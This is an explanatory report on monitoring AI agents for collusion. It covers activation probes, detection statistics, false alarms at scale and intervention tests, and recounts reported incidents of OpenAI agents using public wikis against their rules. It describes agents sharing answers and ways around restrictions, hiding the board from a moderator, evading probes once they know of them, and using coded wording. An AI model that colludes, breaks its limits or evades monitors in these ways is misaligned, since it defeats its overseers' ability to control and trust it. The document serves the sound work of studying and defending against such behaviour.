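A monitor that reads a model's internal activity can often tell which agents have secret instructions to collude, even when their messages look innocent. It is much worse at telling whether an agent has decided to follow those instructions, or at detecting collusion that develops without instructions. The monitoring calculations take almost no computing power, but the monitor needs access to the internal activity of every agent's model, which a company normally has only for models it runs itself.

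### How a probe works

A language model produces each token by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Qwen3-32B, one of the four models that Rose and colleagues tested, has 64 layers with 5,120 activations each. An activation probe uses some of these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is colluding.

To train their probes, Rose and colleagues had groups of agents discuss decisions, with some agents under instructions to collude. They recorded activations from the middle layers at the end of the agents' public messages and labelled them "colluder" or "honest". They rescaled each activation to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that best separated the two groups. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its activations:

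s = d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + … + d₅₁₂₀z₅₁₂₀,

where each z is a rescaled activation and each d is its weight. If there were only two activations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 1 and 2 would score 2.2. An agent with activations of 0.5 and −1 would score −0.5, so the first agent looks more like a colluder.

Computing a probe's score takes 5,120 multiplications per layer, while a model of this size uses roughly 32 billion to write a single token. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes the probes as simple to run and relatively light on computation.

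### From agents' scores to a group score

Rose and colleagues tested five ways to combine evidence from a group of four agents. The agents might score, for example, 2.2, 1.6, 0.1 and −0.5.

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.2.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 1.9 − (−0.2) = 2.1.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the Deception Split, along with the scores' average, variance and range, into a second classifier.
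- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of their scores and trains a classifier on their full activations in that order.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all six pairs.

The first two are versions of the likelihood-ratio tests described earlier for independent scores. The other three lack that justification, but they can detect patterns that don't show in the individual scores.

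### Results on new tasks

Rose and colleagues train the probes on 50 committee scenarios from their benchmark, NARCBench. The scenarios cover 17 domains, such as medicine, finance and cybersecurity. In each, four agents discuss a case for three rounds and then choose between two options. Each scenario has one version in which all four agents are honest and another in which two of them first agree in private to push the worse option. For example, two members of a hospital committee know that the hospital's largest donor wants a liver to go to the patient with the poorer prognosis.

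The researchers used 36 of the 50 collusive runs for training. They discarded runs in which the colluders didn't both vote as planned or showed no sign of coordinating. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. A separate test used the blackjack games that language-model judges had struggled with. The table shows the AUROC for each model:

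| Model | Six other tasks, best method | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three of the six tasks) | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The best results somewhat overstate how well a real monitor would do, because it would have to choose its method in advance. Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B, but it reached only 0.48 for Qwen3-32B on the six other tasks, no better than guessing. Deception Split was the best method for Qwen3-32B on those tasks but the worst for GPT-OSS-20B at blackjack.

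With eight agents instead of four, detection in blackjack stayed almost perfect for Qwen3-32B, but the best method on the other tasks reached only 0.64 to 0.74, depending on the number of colluders.

### Why a high AUROC can hide missed collusion

With Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 on the six other tasks but caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures are compatible because AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would cause far too many false alarms.

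Suppose the scores of honest and collusive groups follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 2, respectively, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A random collusive group then outscores a random honest group 92% of the time. But to keep false alarms to 1%, the monitor must set its threshold at 2.33, above the average collusive score.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Collusion caught |
|---|---|---|
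| 10% | 1.28 | 76% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% |

Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but they can show a similar gap. When Mohsin and Rahman pooled results from NARCBench's six other tasks, the best method for each model they checked had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 but caught only 17% to 23% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Mohsin and Rahman point out that these six tasks include at most 36 honest runs, so a detector can meet a 1% false-alarm rate only by raising no false alarms. The blackjack test has 20 honest games, so even a detector that raises no alarm in any of them could plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

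### Collusion without instructions

The colluding agents in NARCBench are instructed to collude. To study collusion that agents develop on their own, Rose and colleagues used a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents repeatedly check each other's work. Because of a bug, the agents can't send each other enough information to check the work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway, and the researchers counted these rounds as collusive.

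The agents mentioned coordination in their justifications or later reflections in only 2 of the 229. They may have hidden it, or there may have been none. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. The researchers also needed only one agent's approval to count a round, although their definition of collusion requires at least two agents.

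The probes transferred only partially to this task. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three methods that use only the agents' scores did no better than chance. A second experiment imitated the Hugging Face incident. The researchers hoped agents would share solutions on the message board, but only four did so in 1,152 runs, so the AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.74 provide little evidence of how well the methods detect collusion.

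Mohsin and Rahman's own probe also performed at chance on episodes released by Shi, Zhang and Yang, the openly collusive conversations in which simply counting words had worked well.

Probes for deception by single models have a similar problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by only 0.03. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.11, but that requires knowing which type to expect. The choice of instructions used to train the probes accounted for 71% of the variation in their performance.

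### Does a probe detect the instruction or the decision?

Mohsin and Rahman argue that collusion probes mostly detect an instruction to collude, whether or not the agent has decided to follow it. In NARCBench's training data, every colluder had such an instruction and followed it, while no honest agent had one. A probe that detected the instruction would therefore do as well on these data as one that detected the decision.

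*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for the same problem in a single model. Suppose honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, and consider questions where they call for different answers. If the model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate d under the deceptive one, then "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a share

½[(1 − h) + d]

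of cases. For a model that lies 5% of the time under honest instructions and 90% under deceptive ones, the share is 92.5%. For a perfectly obedient model it is 100%, and nothing in the training data favours one interpretation over the other. When the researchers applied such probes to a model's own answers in a game, the probes did not consistently score actual lies higher.

To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman created 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes, plus further committees for particular tests. Some agents, the refusers, receive the same collusion instruction and private invitation as the colluders but are also told in one sentence that they have decided not to take part. They then decline in the private channel. Other agents coordinate in private for honest reasons.

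Mohsin and Rahman first trained a probe with the published NARCBench method, using only colluders and ordinary honest agents. It did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46.

Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in AcMAS, a detector from Xu, Tan and colleagues' *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026). AcMAS averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations differ too much from that average. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, compared with 19% of agents with no special instruction. However, Xu and colleagues designed AcMAS to find agents that have been attacked, for example through malicious prompts, and flagging a refuser may be useful for that purpose.

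A new probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated refusers from colluders with an AUROC of 1.00. But a refuser's prompt contains one sentence that a colluder's doesn't, and the probe could have learned to recognise that sentence. So the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages, and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In repetitions with code review and two other models, it fell from nearly 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

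Part of the fall may instead have occurred because the probe was never trained on activations from colluders without their instruction. But another test, which left the prompts unchanged, also suggests that the probe relies heavily on the instruction. In some episodes, colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for their assigned option. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted.

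NARCBench's blackjack results may have the same weakness. The colluding players have long secret instructions and the honest ones don't, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting any hidden message. Mohsin and Rahman didn't test refusers at blackjack, so this is a guess.

A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful if the monitor can't see them, for instance because a hacker has slipped one into an agent's input. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, the probe usually raised an alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived.

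### Scoring an episode after the vote

The timing of a test can also make a monitor look better than it is. A rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing beforehand.

NARCBench's committee results have this problem. Rose and colleagues scored the committees after the agents had voted and kept only runs in which both colluders voted as planned. Mohsin and Rahman score every attempt before the vote, including the 588 of 1,000 that failed because at least one colluder didn't vote for the assigned option. Their probe still catches 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the tests with refusers show that it does so mostly by detecting the instruction.

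### How much can a text monitor find?

Comparisons with text monitors can also exaggerate what probes add. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the assigned option before the vote, so even a very capable text monitor may find no evidence of collusion in the public discussion.

Mohsin and Rahman tried to measure this limit. They had a language model label which option each message supported. Three people checked 60 of the labels, and their majority verdict agreed with the model on 97% of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught 5% of collusion attempts, and none of those in which the colluders stayed silent about their option. The probe caught 77% of the silent attempts.

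However, the better of the two language-model judges described earlier caught 25% of the same attempts, so the 5% isn't an upper limit for text monitors. Tone, hedging and word choice can evidently help reveal an attempt even when the agent's position doesn't.

Some of the silent attempts may not count as collusion either. Only 19% of the successful attempts were silent, which means roughly six out of seven silent attempts failed. In each failed attempt, at least one colluder neither argued publicly for the assigned option nor voted for it. Under Rose and colleagues' definition, an agent that takes no harmful action isn't colluding, even if it has promised to.

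### Evidence of agents' own decisions

To find out whether activations contain any sign of an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them that taking part was up to them. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell joiners from refusers can't rely on the instruction, because all of them received it. The table compares its AUROC with that of the earlier probe:

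| Agents compared | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction suggests that the activations reflect the decision to some extent. But as a monitor of whole committees, the new probe caught only 19% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding more types of honest agent to its training data raised this to 45%, while adding more examples of joiners hardly helped. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, so it seems to have learned, in part, to recognise agreement.

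In another experiment, no prompt mentioned collusion. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on colluders' replies, after removing the instruction that had produced them. In a pilot, agents using this copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while agents using a control copy, fine-tuned on honest coordinators' replies, never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders distinguished the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, and it did almost as well on messages written before any colluder had publicly supported the option.

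The alarm thresholds didn't carry over to these agents. One probe flagged every collusive run but also 21% of the runs with the control copy. Another, trained on free choices, raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The test covered only ten scenarios. The probes may also have responded to the style of the colluders' replies, which the fine-tuned copy had learned along with their goal.

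In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that activations can reveal what text can't, though only for single agents. They trained two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having a particular goal, so the same words were a lie from one model and true from the other. Their probe separated the two kinds of denial with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

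Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether their model uses the pattern that their probe detects. Erasing the pattern from colluders' activations reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern made no such difference, so the model seems to use the pattern when it colludes. Adding the pattern to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, so the pattern alone isn't enough to cause collusion.

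### Agents that know about the probe

Rose and colleagues report that *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (Das, Ponde and colleagues, 2026) studied colluders that know they are being monitored. NARCBench probes still scored most of them higher than honest agents, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

In the bell-curve example, suppose a warning about the probe lowers every group's score by 1. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But at the old threshold of 2.33, the monitor now catches 9% of collusive groups instead of 37%, and its false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.04%. Lowering the threshold by 1 would restore both rates.

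Mohsin and Rahman saw much the same pattern. Their monitor's recall fell from 87% to 71% when agents knew about it, and to 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms almost disappeared, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. But to reset it correctly, an operator needs scores from honest agents given the same warning, and the operator may not know when its agents have found out about the monitor.

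A new task can shift scores in the other direction. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on one of their two tasks and applied it to the other. The actual rates were 2.5% and 4%.

These agents tried to evade the probe only because they were prompted to. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman tested agents trained to keep their scores low, which might be much harder to catch.

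### Who can look inside the models?

A company that runs all the agents in a team can use probes if it developed the models or if their weights are openly available. Developers can also monitor the models they provide to customers. But a customer who uses a closed model sees only its output.

In the advertising auction, the website can't inspect the agents of twenty other companies. It could ask each company to run a probe and report the score, but a company that profits from collusion has a reason to report a low one. Even honest scores might be hard to compare, because a probe's weights fit only the model whose activations it was trained on. If several companies use the same provider's model, the provider could examine all their agents, but it would need to know which ones are bidding against each other.

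OpenAI itself ran the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it could have used probes on all of the roughly 1,200 that shared the message board. Oxford Engineering reports that about 700 of them later joined the attack. Hugging Face could observe only what those agents did to its systems.

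## What changes when there are hundreds or thousands of agents?

Large numbers of agents cause problems for both colluders and monitors. Competing sellers find it harder to keep prices high as more of them join the market, at least if they can't talk to each other. A monitor that checks more groups gets more false alarms, and it usually sees a smaller share of what the agents do.

### Collusion among two to five sellers

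*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested markets with two to five sellers, all copies of the same version of DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. The sellers were instructed to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's. They could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Each market ran ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Collusion counted as sustained once prices were stable and above the competitive level.

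| Sellers | Average rounds before sustained collusion | Price above the competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195.1 | 22% |
| 3 | 208.3 | 36% |
| 4 | 542.1 | 11% |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | 3% |

The last column probably understates how high prices stayed in the larger markets. It seems to compare prices in all four markets with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. For example, four sellers charged about $1.63 in a typical run, 11% more than $1.47. But competitive prices normally fall as sellers join. The demand formula from Calvano's simulations gives the same $1.47 for two sellers but about $1.31 for five. If the experiment used that formula, five sellers still charged about 15% above the competitive price, even though they never met the test for sustained collusion.

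Economists have long expected collusion to get harder in larger groups, because each member receives a smaller share of the profit and gains more by cheating. Suppose N sellers split a profit of 1 equally in each round. Any of them can take the whole profit once by undercutting the others, after which nobody earns anything. If a seller values the next round's profit at δ times this round's, cooperation is worth 1/[N(1 − δ)] to it in total. That is at least 1 if

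δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Two sellers therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, 20 sellers need 0.95 and 1,000 sellers need 0.999.

With a δ of 0.95, the five sellers in the experiment were patient enough to collude both in this simple model and under Calvano's formula, which requires a δ of only about 0.62. Their difficulty was more likely in settling on a price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* attributes this difficulty to uncertainty about what the others would do, since the sellers' written reasoning became more defensive as the market grew.

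### Differences between the sellers

Some differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. Prices were 10% above the competitive level, instead of 22%, when one seller optimized only for immediate profit, and 7% above it when one had no access to the other's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning algorithm never reached sustained collusion, apparently because the algorithm didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady.

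A difference in model size had little effect on the final price. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion charged 21% above the competitive level, though they took 458 rounds to reach that price. The smaller model followed the larger one.

A thousand agents from a thousand companies would probably differ in patience, data and software, but a thousand copies of one model with the same prompt might not. Collusion also doesn't have to include the whole market. In the advertising auction, three of the twenty bidders are enough, because they represent the companies that value the slot most.

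### Do these limits apply to agents that can talk?

They probably apply less when two sellers can exchange messages, because the sellers can agree on a price directly instead of spending 195 rounds hinting at it. The eight firms in the See-Gaster cartel allocated contracts at regular meetings. However, sellers that talk are still tempted to undercut each other, so the condition on δ still matters for them.

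The number of agents matters much less when they don't compete with each other. About 1,200 agents shared a message board in the Hugging Face incident, far more than the five sellers that failed to collude. An agent that shares a useful answer usually loses little, and the recipient can't take away its profit by cheating. The group therefore doesn't need to detect or punish cheats, a need that makes large cartels fragile. Limits measured in pricing experiments are weak evidence of how many agents can collude in this way.

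### False alarms in 10,000 groups

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 groups of agents, 10 of which collude. The operator's monitor catches 45% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate, like one of the activation probes from the previous section. It catches four or five of the colluding groups and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 6,700 honest test runs with no false alarms.

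The operator could instead check every flagged group a second time. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about two colluding groups and one honest group would remain flagged, and the other eight colluding groups would have escaped. But the mistakes may well be related, because honest agents that coordinated in private caused the probe's worst false alarms and might also look suspicious to a human reader.

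Human review is feasible if the monitor selects few enough cases. AI News reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own agents sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every conversation that employees had reported, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much the monitor and the employees both missed.

### Testing half a million pairs

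A monitor that compares every agent with every other must also correct for the number of tests. A thousand agents form

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs. If nobody colludes and the monitor tests every pair at the 1% level, it should expect 4,995 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. It works because the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their individual chances. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, the monitor must test each pair at a level of 0.05/499,500, or about one in ten million.

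The table makes the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for coalitions. It shows how many standard deviations above average a pair must score to raise an alarm, and how much more data the monitor needs for an even chance of catching a colluding pair:

| Agents | Pairs | Alarm threshold | Data needed, compared with one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 time |
| 20 | 190 | 3.5 | 4.4 times |
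| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.2 | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 7.3 | 20 times |

An auditor can collect the extra data if the agents keep interacting. Otherwise, the stricter threshold misses many more colluding pairs. For example, if colluding pairs score on average only two standard deviations above honest ones, a threshold of 5.2 standard deviations catches fewer than one in a thousand of them.

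A monitor can be less strict if it tolerates some false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the average share of alarms that are false to a chosen level, q. The monitor computes p for each pair, as in the sequential test described earlier. It ranks the m pairs from the lowest p to the highest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k pairs.

Suppose ten colluders form 45 linked pairs, and the monitor accepts a q of 10%. It can flag all 45 if their p values are below 45 × 0.1/499,500, or about nine in a million, which is 90 times the Bonferroni threshold. The guarantee can fail when the tests are related in certain ways, which may happen here because many pairs share an agent.

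Neither method helps with links that are real but innocent. If 1% of honest pairs respond to the same news, the monitor will eventually flag all of them, roughly 5,000 pairs, unless it adjusts for the news.

### Seeing only some of the agents

These calculations assume that the monitor can see every agent and tell them apart. When thousands of agents work for different companies on different websites, the monitor probably can't do either.

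A monitor that sees a random tenth of 1,000 agents sees only about a hundredth of the pairs, because a pair counts only if the monitor sees both agents. If ten of the agents collude, it has a 26% chance of seeing at least two of them. It may also see only part of what each agent does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public data on incidents leave out an agent's browser history and chain of thought (its written reasoning).

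A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Each copy, called an instance, may last only a few minutes or use several names. If a monitor treats one instance's names as different agents, it can miss patterns that build up over time. For example, the colluding pair from the first section, which took about 1,100 rounds to detect, could change names every 50 rounds, so no pair of names would produce enough data. A monitor that treats several instances as one agent can mistake a coalition for a single agent with consistent habits.

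A company can give each of its own instances a permanent identifier, but an outsider has to infer which instances belong together from clues such as their names, wording, timing and internet addresses.

### A message board on a public wiki

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three co-authors had to rely on such clues for *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki in September 2026. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

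The agents seem to have been answering timed series of questions that required looking up facts online. They were supposed to read websites without posting anything, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and share ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and her co-authors call this collusion because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers hadn't intended.

The main events were:

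| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents first post successfully on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Internet addresses related to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The posts stop abruptly, except for a few on 1 and 2 July |
| Late August | The researchers discover the posts |
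| 4 September | They publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that the agents were its own |

The researchers started looking for other agents online after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. They found the posts about three months after the first one appeared and nearly two months after the last.

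Several clues pointed to OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, describes edits at superhuman speed and an intense focus on the kind of technical questions used to test models. About half the users had names that suggested a connection to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees appeared to have visited the site repeatedly.

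None of these clues was conclusive. Anybody can put "OpenAI" in a username, Azure has many other customers, and OpenAI's staff could have been investigating somebody else's agents. Together the clues made a strong case, but the link was an inference until OpenAI confirmed it.

The number of agents is still unknown. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names, but some agents could have used several names or shared one with other agents.

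### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI first told Reuters that it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. It also denied a suggestion by Reuters' sources that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The next day it published a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full. OpenAI wrote that it had considered the "wiki incident" similar to examples of misalignment (unintended model behaviour) it had already disclosed. It added that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, and promised to publish a framework in the following weeks.

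Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the statement left out when OpenAI had learned about the wiki. The posts stopped a day after the first visit from an OpenAI-related address, so the researchers infer that OpenAI found out in June and intervened. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the report came out, which is consistent with this inference but doesn't confirm it. The European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when.

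We also don't know why thousands of posts ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, so new instances didn't have to discover the wiki themselves. The researchers could read only the agents' posts, but OpenAI has the agents' chains of thought, which might show why they chose that site and whether they understood that they were breaking the rules.

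### More sites, less certainty

Other investigators soon found similar posts on other sites. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings from six individuals or groups. Many had searched for text, usernames or obscure questions from the German wiki, such as questions about cancer rates in Iowa. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that there were more than 10 additional sites, but their counts differed. Von Arx's group counted 23 and considered every estimate incomplete. OpenAI replied that its own wider review had so far found nothing as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face incident.

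Finding related posts by matching text and names takes little effort, but it doesn't prove who wrote them. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), one researcher gave the published data to his own AI agent and was sharing new sites within hours. A volunteer group he belongs to had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a few posts, and no one had linked most of the new sites to a company.

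Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, extended the search to the public records of a web security service. They found agent activity from as early as 6 March, more than two months before the first wiki posts. They linked part of the later activity to the wiki agents because it targeted the same sources with similar tactics and collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. They also found weaker evidence of agent activity from November 2025, but were less confident that it came from the same agents.

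Agents can share a page without colluding. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that agents probably operated by OpenAI had used its public note-taking tool. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's conclusion that the agents' notes "did not appear to turn into coordination". A monitor that treated every shared document as a covert channel would have raised a false alarm here.

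### Why did nobody raise the alarm sooner?

The agents made little effort to disguise what their messages meant. Anyone could have read the posts, and a basic text search could have found many of them. But the agents did try to keep the board running. When they noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made a backup whose name started with "ZZZ".

The moderator noticed the posts nine days after they began, but had no reason to know that OpenAI had forbidden its agents to post. OpenAI knew the rules but apparently didn't look at the wiki for another 19 days. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company to ask how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts over several weeks. Computational hardness is unlikely to explain the failure, because the posts were readable text on a public website.

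Even investigators with inside access can struggle with the volume of data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the separate Hugging Face incident. It had the message board posts and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication.

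The wiki case doesn't show how often agents collude unnoticed. Investigators found them partly because the agents wrote plain text, reused phrases and put "OpenAI" in their names, all of which agents could easily avoid. A commenter on Expertium's page on the forum LessWrong warns that repeatedly closing readable channels could eventually push agents towards steganography, but also sees reasons not to worry much about this yet.

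## Does intervening make detection easier than watching?

Intervening can make detection much easier, because the monitor can create a situation in which colluders and honest agents would act differently. A monitor that only watches has to wait for such a situation, which colluders have good reason to avoid. In theory, a platform that designs its own tests could identify every coalition among 1,000 agents in 11 rounds. But many monitors lack the control over agents that these tests require, and the tests work best when colluders don't know about them. An operator may do better to remove whatever makes the agents collude.

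### Games that reveal who shares profits

Suppose a platform gives agent B a button that costs B $1 to press and pays agent A $2. If B cares only about its own money, it won't press the button. If A and B pool their profits, B will press it, because together they gain $1.

This game comes from *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024). *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) had introduced the general problem with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that works in much the same way. The platform wants to know how the agents are divided into coalitions, and some agents may be on their own. Ten agents can be divided in 115,975 ways.

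In the 2023 version, the platform learns from each game only whether anybody departed from the suggested behaviour. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Sixteen answers can distinguish only 65,536 cases and 17 can distinguish 131,072, so ten agents require at least 17 answers. For n agents, the minimum grows roughly as n log₂ n. Intuitively, the platform must find out which of up to n groups each agent belongs to, which takes about log₂ n answers per agent.

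Xu and colleagues come close to this minimum by combining games. If the platform gives buttons to 500 agents at once, and each button pays A, a single answer shows whether A has a partner among them. If A does, the platform tests half of the group, then a quarter, and so on until it finds the partner. The full method takes at most n log₂ n + 3n games.

*Deviate or Not* assumes the platform can see which agents pressed their buttons, so it gets one answer per agent in every round. The platform numbers the agents and first asks each one, in effect, whether it has a partner with a lower number. The searches for those agents' lowest-numbered partners can then run in parallel, each halving its list of candidates every round.

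| | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of yes-or-no answers | 17 | 6,403 |
| Games needed by the 2023 method, at most | 63 | 12,965 |
| Games needed to test every pair separately | 45 | 499,500 |
| Rounds needed with one answer per agent, at most | 5 | 11 |

With 10,000 agents, 15 rounds are enough to find even a coalition of two. No known fast method finds such small coalitions in a random network of links, because the evidence is spread over relations that each look ordinary on their own. Here the platform chooses which relations to test, so each agent's answer is informative.

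### Can a real platform use these games?

Most platforms can't hand out buttons, but an auction site can do something similar with minimum prices. Suppose an item is worth $1 to A and nothing to anyone else. The site sets A's minimum price at $1 and everyone else's at zero. A can't profit by buying the item, but a partner can win it with a bid of one cent, pay nothing and pass it on to A. With 1,000 bidders and no coalition larger than three, the method in *Deviate or Not* needs at most 44 auctions.

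However, this requires the site to decide what the item is worth to each bidder. The 2023 paper has a method that needs control only over the minimum prices, but it takes roughly 41,000 auctions for 1,000 bidders. Both methods assume that the winner can hand the item to a partner, which may be impossible with an advertising slot. The site also loses money whenever it sells an item for nothing.

Xu and colleagues list further limits of their model. Coalitions never change during the test, agents don't know that it is a test, and they always choose the most profitable action for their coalition. The platform also sees every agent's answer without error.

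Errors are the easiest of these problems to fix. The five-round method for ten agents uses up to 30 answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong, and one mistake can send the search to the wrong half of the list. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this chance to about 1%, but takes 15 rounds instead of five.

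Colluders that recognise the test are a bigger problem. A coalition can hide a cartel worth thousands of dollars by giving up one dollar in the button test. The platform could increase the amount, but then it would have to pay more to colluders that don't recognise the test.

The game may also miss real colluders. The three bidders in the advertising auction take turns winning but don't share their profits, so none of them would press a button that only benefits another unless it expected a favour in return. But a language model trained to be helpful might press the button for anybody, since the group as a whole gains a dollar, and it would then look like a member of every coalition.

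### Rewording a message to see who reacts

An operator can also intervene in agents' ordinary work. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, changes the wording of a message but not its meaning, and checks whether the recipient acts differently. Most recipients should react the same way to both versions, but one that reads a code in the wording won't.

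The experiment used simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers, all copies of a DeepSeek model. In some markets, two sellers shared a bonus and a secret code. The second seller was supposed to keep its price if the first seller's message began with S and lower it if the message began with L. The first seller's messages came from a script of eight harmless remarks, each with an S version and an L version, and the letters followed a random schedule. The script was the same in markets without a code, so nobody could have detected the code by reading these messages alone.

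Denamganaï then took the recorded prompts and reran the second seller several times with the original message and several times with a reworded one. The same prompts also went to an outsider, a fresh copy of the model in the second seller's position but without its private instructions and notes. The size of each agent's reaction is the total variation distance between its actions before and after the rewording,

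TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of reruns in which it takes action a. For example, if the partner lowers its price in 80% of reruns with the original message and 20% with the reworded one, and otherwise keeps it, the distance is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The test subtracts the distance that random variation alone would produce, then subtracts the outsider's reaction from the partner's.

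For comparison, a monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion:

| Type of market | Partner's reaction minus outsider's | Markets the message monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
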